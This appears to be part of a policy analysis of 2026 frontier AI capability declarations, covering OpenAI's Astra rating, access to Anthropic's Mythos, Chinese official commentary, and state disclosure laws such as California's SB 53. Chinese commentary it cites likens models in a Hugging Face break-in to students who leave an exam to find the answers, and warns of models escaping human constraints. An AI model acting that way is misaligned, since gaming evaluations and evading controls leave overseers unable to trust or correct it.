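In August, OpenAI promised to have government agencies test Astra. It submitted the model for review before the September release, under a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the administration. The agreement's terms aren't public (Fortune, 2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the testing "standard" and the partnership "very good", but declined to describe the process because he didn't want to misstate its details.

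Outsiders therefore know that the government examined Astra, but not what it found. OpenAI based its September 1 finding on its own tests and expert assessments, and cited no government result. The release also does not show that officials agreed with the Critical rating. They may have thought OpenAI was overcautious, or they may have agreed with the rating and been satisfied with the safeguards.

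The government treated Fable 5, for which Anthropic had announced no new threshold, more harshly than it apparently treated Astra, which had the highest rating OpenAI can give. But Anthropic had resisted a request to wait, while OpenAI had already delayed its model. By September, the government had also had three more months to prepare. These differences make it impossible to tell whether declaring Astra Critical helped or hurt OpenAI, but the declaration didn't automatically lead to a ban.

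### Who got access outside the United States

In May, only 40 American and British institutions had access to Mythos, according to The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted "Mythos" AI Model*, which draws on reporting by The New York Times. In April, Schneier had put the number at about 50 organizations. A representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access, and the company immediately refused. The request caused alarm in the US National Security Council.

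Access to a model affects what a government can learn from an announcement about it. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos, so Britain didn't have to rely on Anthropic's claims about what the model could do. If the count of 40 is right, a bank supervisor in Frankfurt or Singapore had to rely on those claims and on whatever Britain published.

The June export controls then applied to allies and adversaries alike, blocking foreign governments, companies and individuals. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) describes how such improvised decisions made it harder for Washington to persuade other countries to build on American AI. In late June, the State Department was expanding Pax Silica, its effort to create an American-led bloc for AI and chips. Meanwhile, Chinese models were improving and cost much less. An ally might well have accepted that America had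 the best models and still thought it risky to depend on them.

### How China read the announcements

Authoritative Chinese texts have discussed the dangers of frontier AI without treating American declarations as proof of an American lead. The most important source is Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. On July 24, its website published 钟 (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), a commentary on the Hugging Face break-in. It appeared two weeks before OpenAI's first notice about Astra, so it was a response to an accident rather than a declaration.

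钟 compares the models in OpenAI's account of the break-in to a student who climbs out of an exam room to search the teacher's office for the answers, and blames America's market-led approach for putting too little emphasis on safety. An admirer could have read the same account as a sign of great skill. A company that publishes evidence of a dangerous ability may hope to seem both capable and responsible, but a foreign government can conclude that it is careless.

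In August, news organizations reported more direct concern about Mythos. The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons* cites sources who said Chinese officials thought such models could serve as offensive weapons and wanted to know why Anthropic had denied China access for normal purposes. Beijing had no immediate plans to act against American developers but was preparing countermeasures. The officials apparently thought the United States had something valuable that China lacked, and no other Chinese reaction comes as close to acknowledging an American lead. But the sources are anonymous, and Beijing also had diplomatic reasons to complain. It was preparing for Xi Jinping's planned visit to the United States in September, and Bessent had threatened sanctions over stolen AI technology after Moonshot released a model said to rival the best American ones, as The Next Web reported.

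Chinese officials also resisted the American alarm that followed Astra's release. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, describes China as rejecting "fearmongering" about AI wiping out humanity. The columnist, Catherine Thorbecke, thinks Beijing is more immediately worried that people will use AI to tear society apart.

Three weeks after OpenAI declared Astra Critical, the Chinese essay *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026) used hacking scores to argue that the gap with America was closing. It credits the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with 84.5 points on CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5. The comparison leaves out Astra and covers only one narrow skill. In a joint assessment, the British and American governments found another leading Chinese model, Kimi K3, well behind at complete attacks. Still, the essay shows how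 an audience that doesn't want to concede a rival's lead can choose a test where the rival isn't ahead.

The strongest warning came on November 16 in Qiushi itself. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, 青 (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. The essay doesn't name any company, model or safety framework. It discusses who is ahead, citing World Bank figures that a few developed countries have 87% of large models, 86% of AI startups and 91% of the industry's venture capital. 青 presents this as an injustice to developing countries, which have little say in the rules. The essay criticizes export controls and exclusive "small circles" of countries, and recommends starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects,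 such as disaster relief and public health.

Scholars disagree about how significant the essay is. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others may see it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it doesn't call for AI development to slow down. The translation is also somewhat uncertain, since some Chinese readers understand the key phrase as a looser "intelligence burst".

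Four days after the essay came out, and a day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. Bessent added that they agreed humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's official record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. By then both governments were willing to talk about AI as a shared danger, which they could do without agreeing on who was ahead.

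### What state laws make companies publish

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has taken part of the decision to make a declaration out of companies' hands. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Such a developer must publish a framework describing the thresholds it uses to identify potentially catastrophic capabilities, and must follow it. Whenever it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of:

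- its assessments of catastrophic risk under the framework
- the results
- how far outside evaluators were involved.

A system card can meet these requirements. The developer may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but it must say what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

The companies still write their own thresholds, so the law doesn't make a High rating from OpenAI comparable with a rating from Anthropic. The law defines catastrophic risk as starting at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Its casualty threshold is far below the thousands in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But the law counts cyberattacks only if a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight, which resembles OpenAI's Critical tier more than its High tier.

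Companies still don't have to tell the public about models they haven't released. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months, but these summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. OpenAI first warned the public about Astra almost four weeks before its release, which this part of the law doesn't require.

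A developer that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue for it. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million and added an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The fine is tiny for the largest companies, since Anthropic earned about $1 million every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Whistleblower protections may do more to keep companies honest, because the employees who assess these risks can report a violation to the attorney general and the company is barred from retaliating.

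Two more states will have similar laws from January 2027. New York's RAISE Act will require developers with over $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Of the three states, only Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 under SB 315 (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor could catch a company that published a misleading result or failed to run a promised test.

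### What silence means when companies must report

When reporting is voluntary, a developer that says nothing about a threshold may have found its model to be below it, found a crossing and not disclosed it, or not tested the model. Under SB 53, a large developer that releases a covered model has to publish its assessment. If the assessment mentions no crossing, readers can reasonably infer that the developer judged the model to be below its thresholds.

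The law may also make declarations less informative. A company that wrongly reports that its model is below a threshold risks a fine and embarrassment, whereas one that "cannot rule out" a crossing risks very little. More companies with borderline models may therefore choose the second option. Suppose that 20 of 100 new models really are over a threshold, with invented figures for how companies behave:

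| | Voluntary reporting | Compulsory reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations for models over the threshold | 12 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Declarations for models below it | 3 of 80 | 15 of 80 |
| Chance that a declared model is over | 80% | 56% |
| Chance that an undeclared model is over | 9% | 1.5% |

In this example, compulsory reporting makes a company's silence much more reassuring, but it makes a declaration weaker evidence that a model is dangerous. A declaration is also weaker evidence of a marketing campaign, because the company had to publish something. Early warnings are still voluntary, so they are better evidence of a company's motives than the reports it must publish at release.

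This reasoning doesn't apply to models outside the law. SB 53 doesn't require a published assessment from a developer that reaches the same abilities with fewer than 10^26 operations, or from a foreign developer that stays out of California. Silence from either is as ambiguous as it was before the law.

Members of Congress have proposed going further, though none of the three main proposals had become law by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They differ in how closely they would tie a release to the government's judgment:

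- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

If a company needed approval to release a model, the release would show that officials considered the model safe enough. It wouldn't show how capable the model was, since a weak model and a strong one with good safeguards could both pass. To learn which company was ahead, rivals and investors would need the government to give every company's models the same tests and publish the scores. Officials might have good reason not to publish them, because a public ranking of models by hacking ability would also help thieves decide which one to steal.
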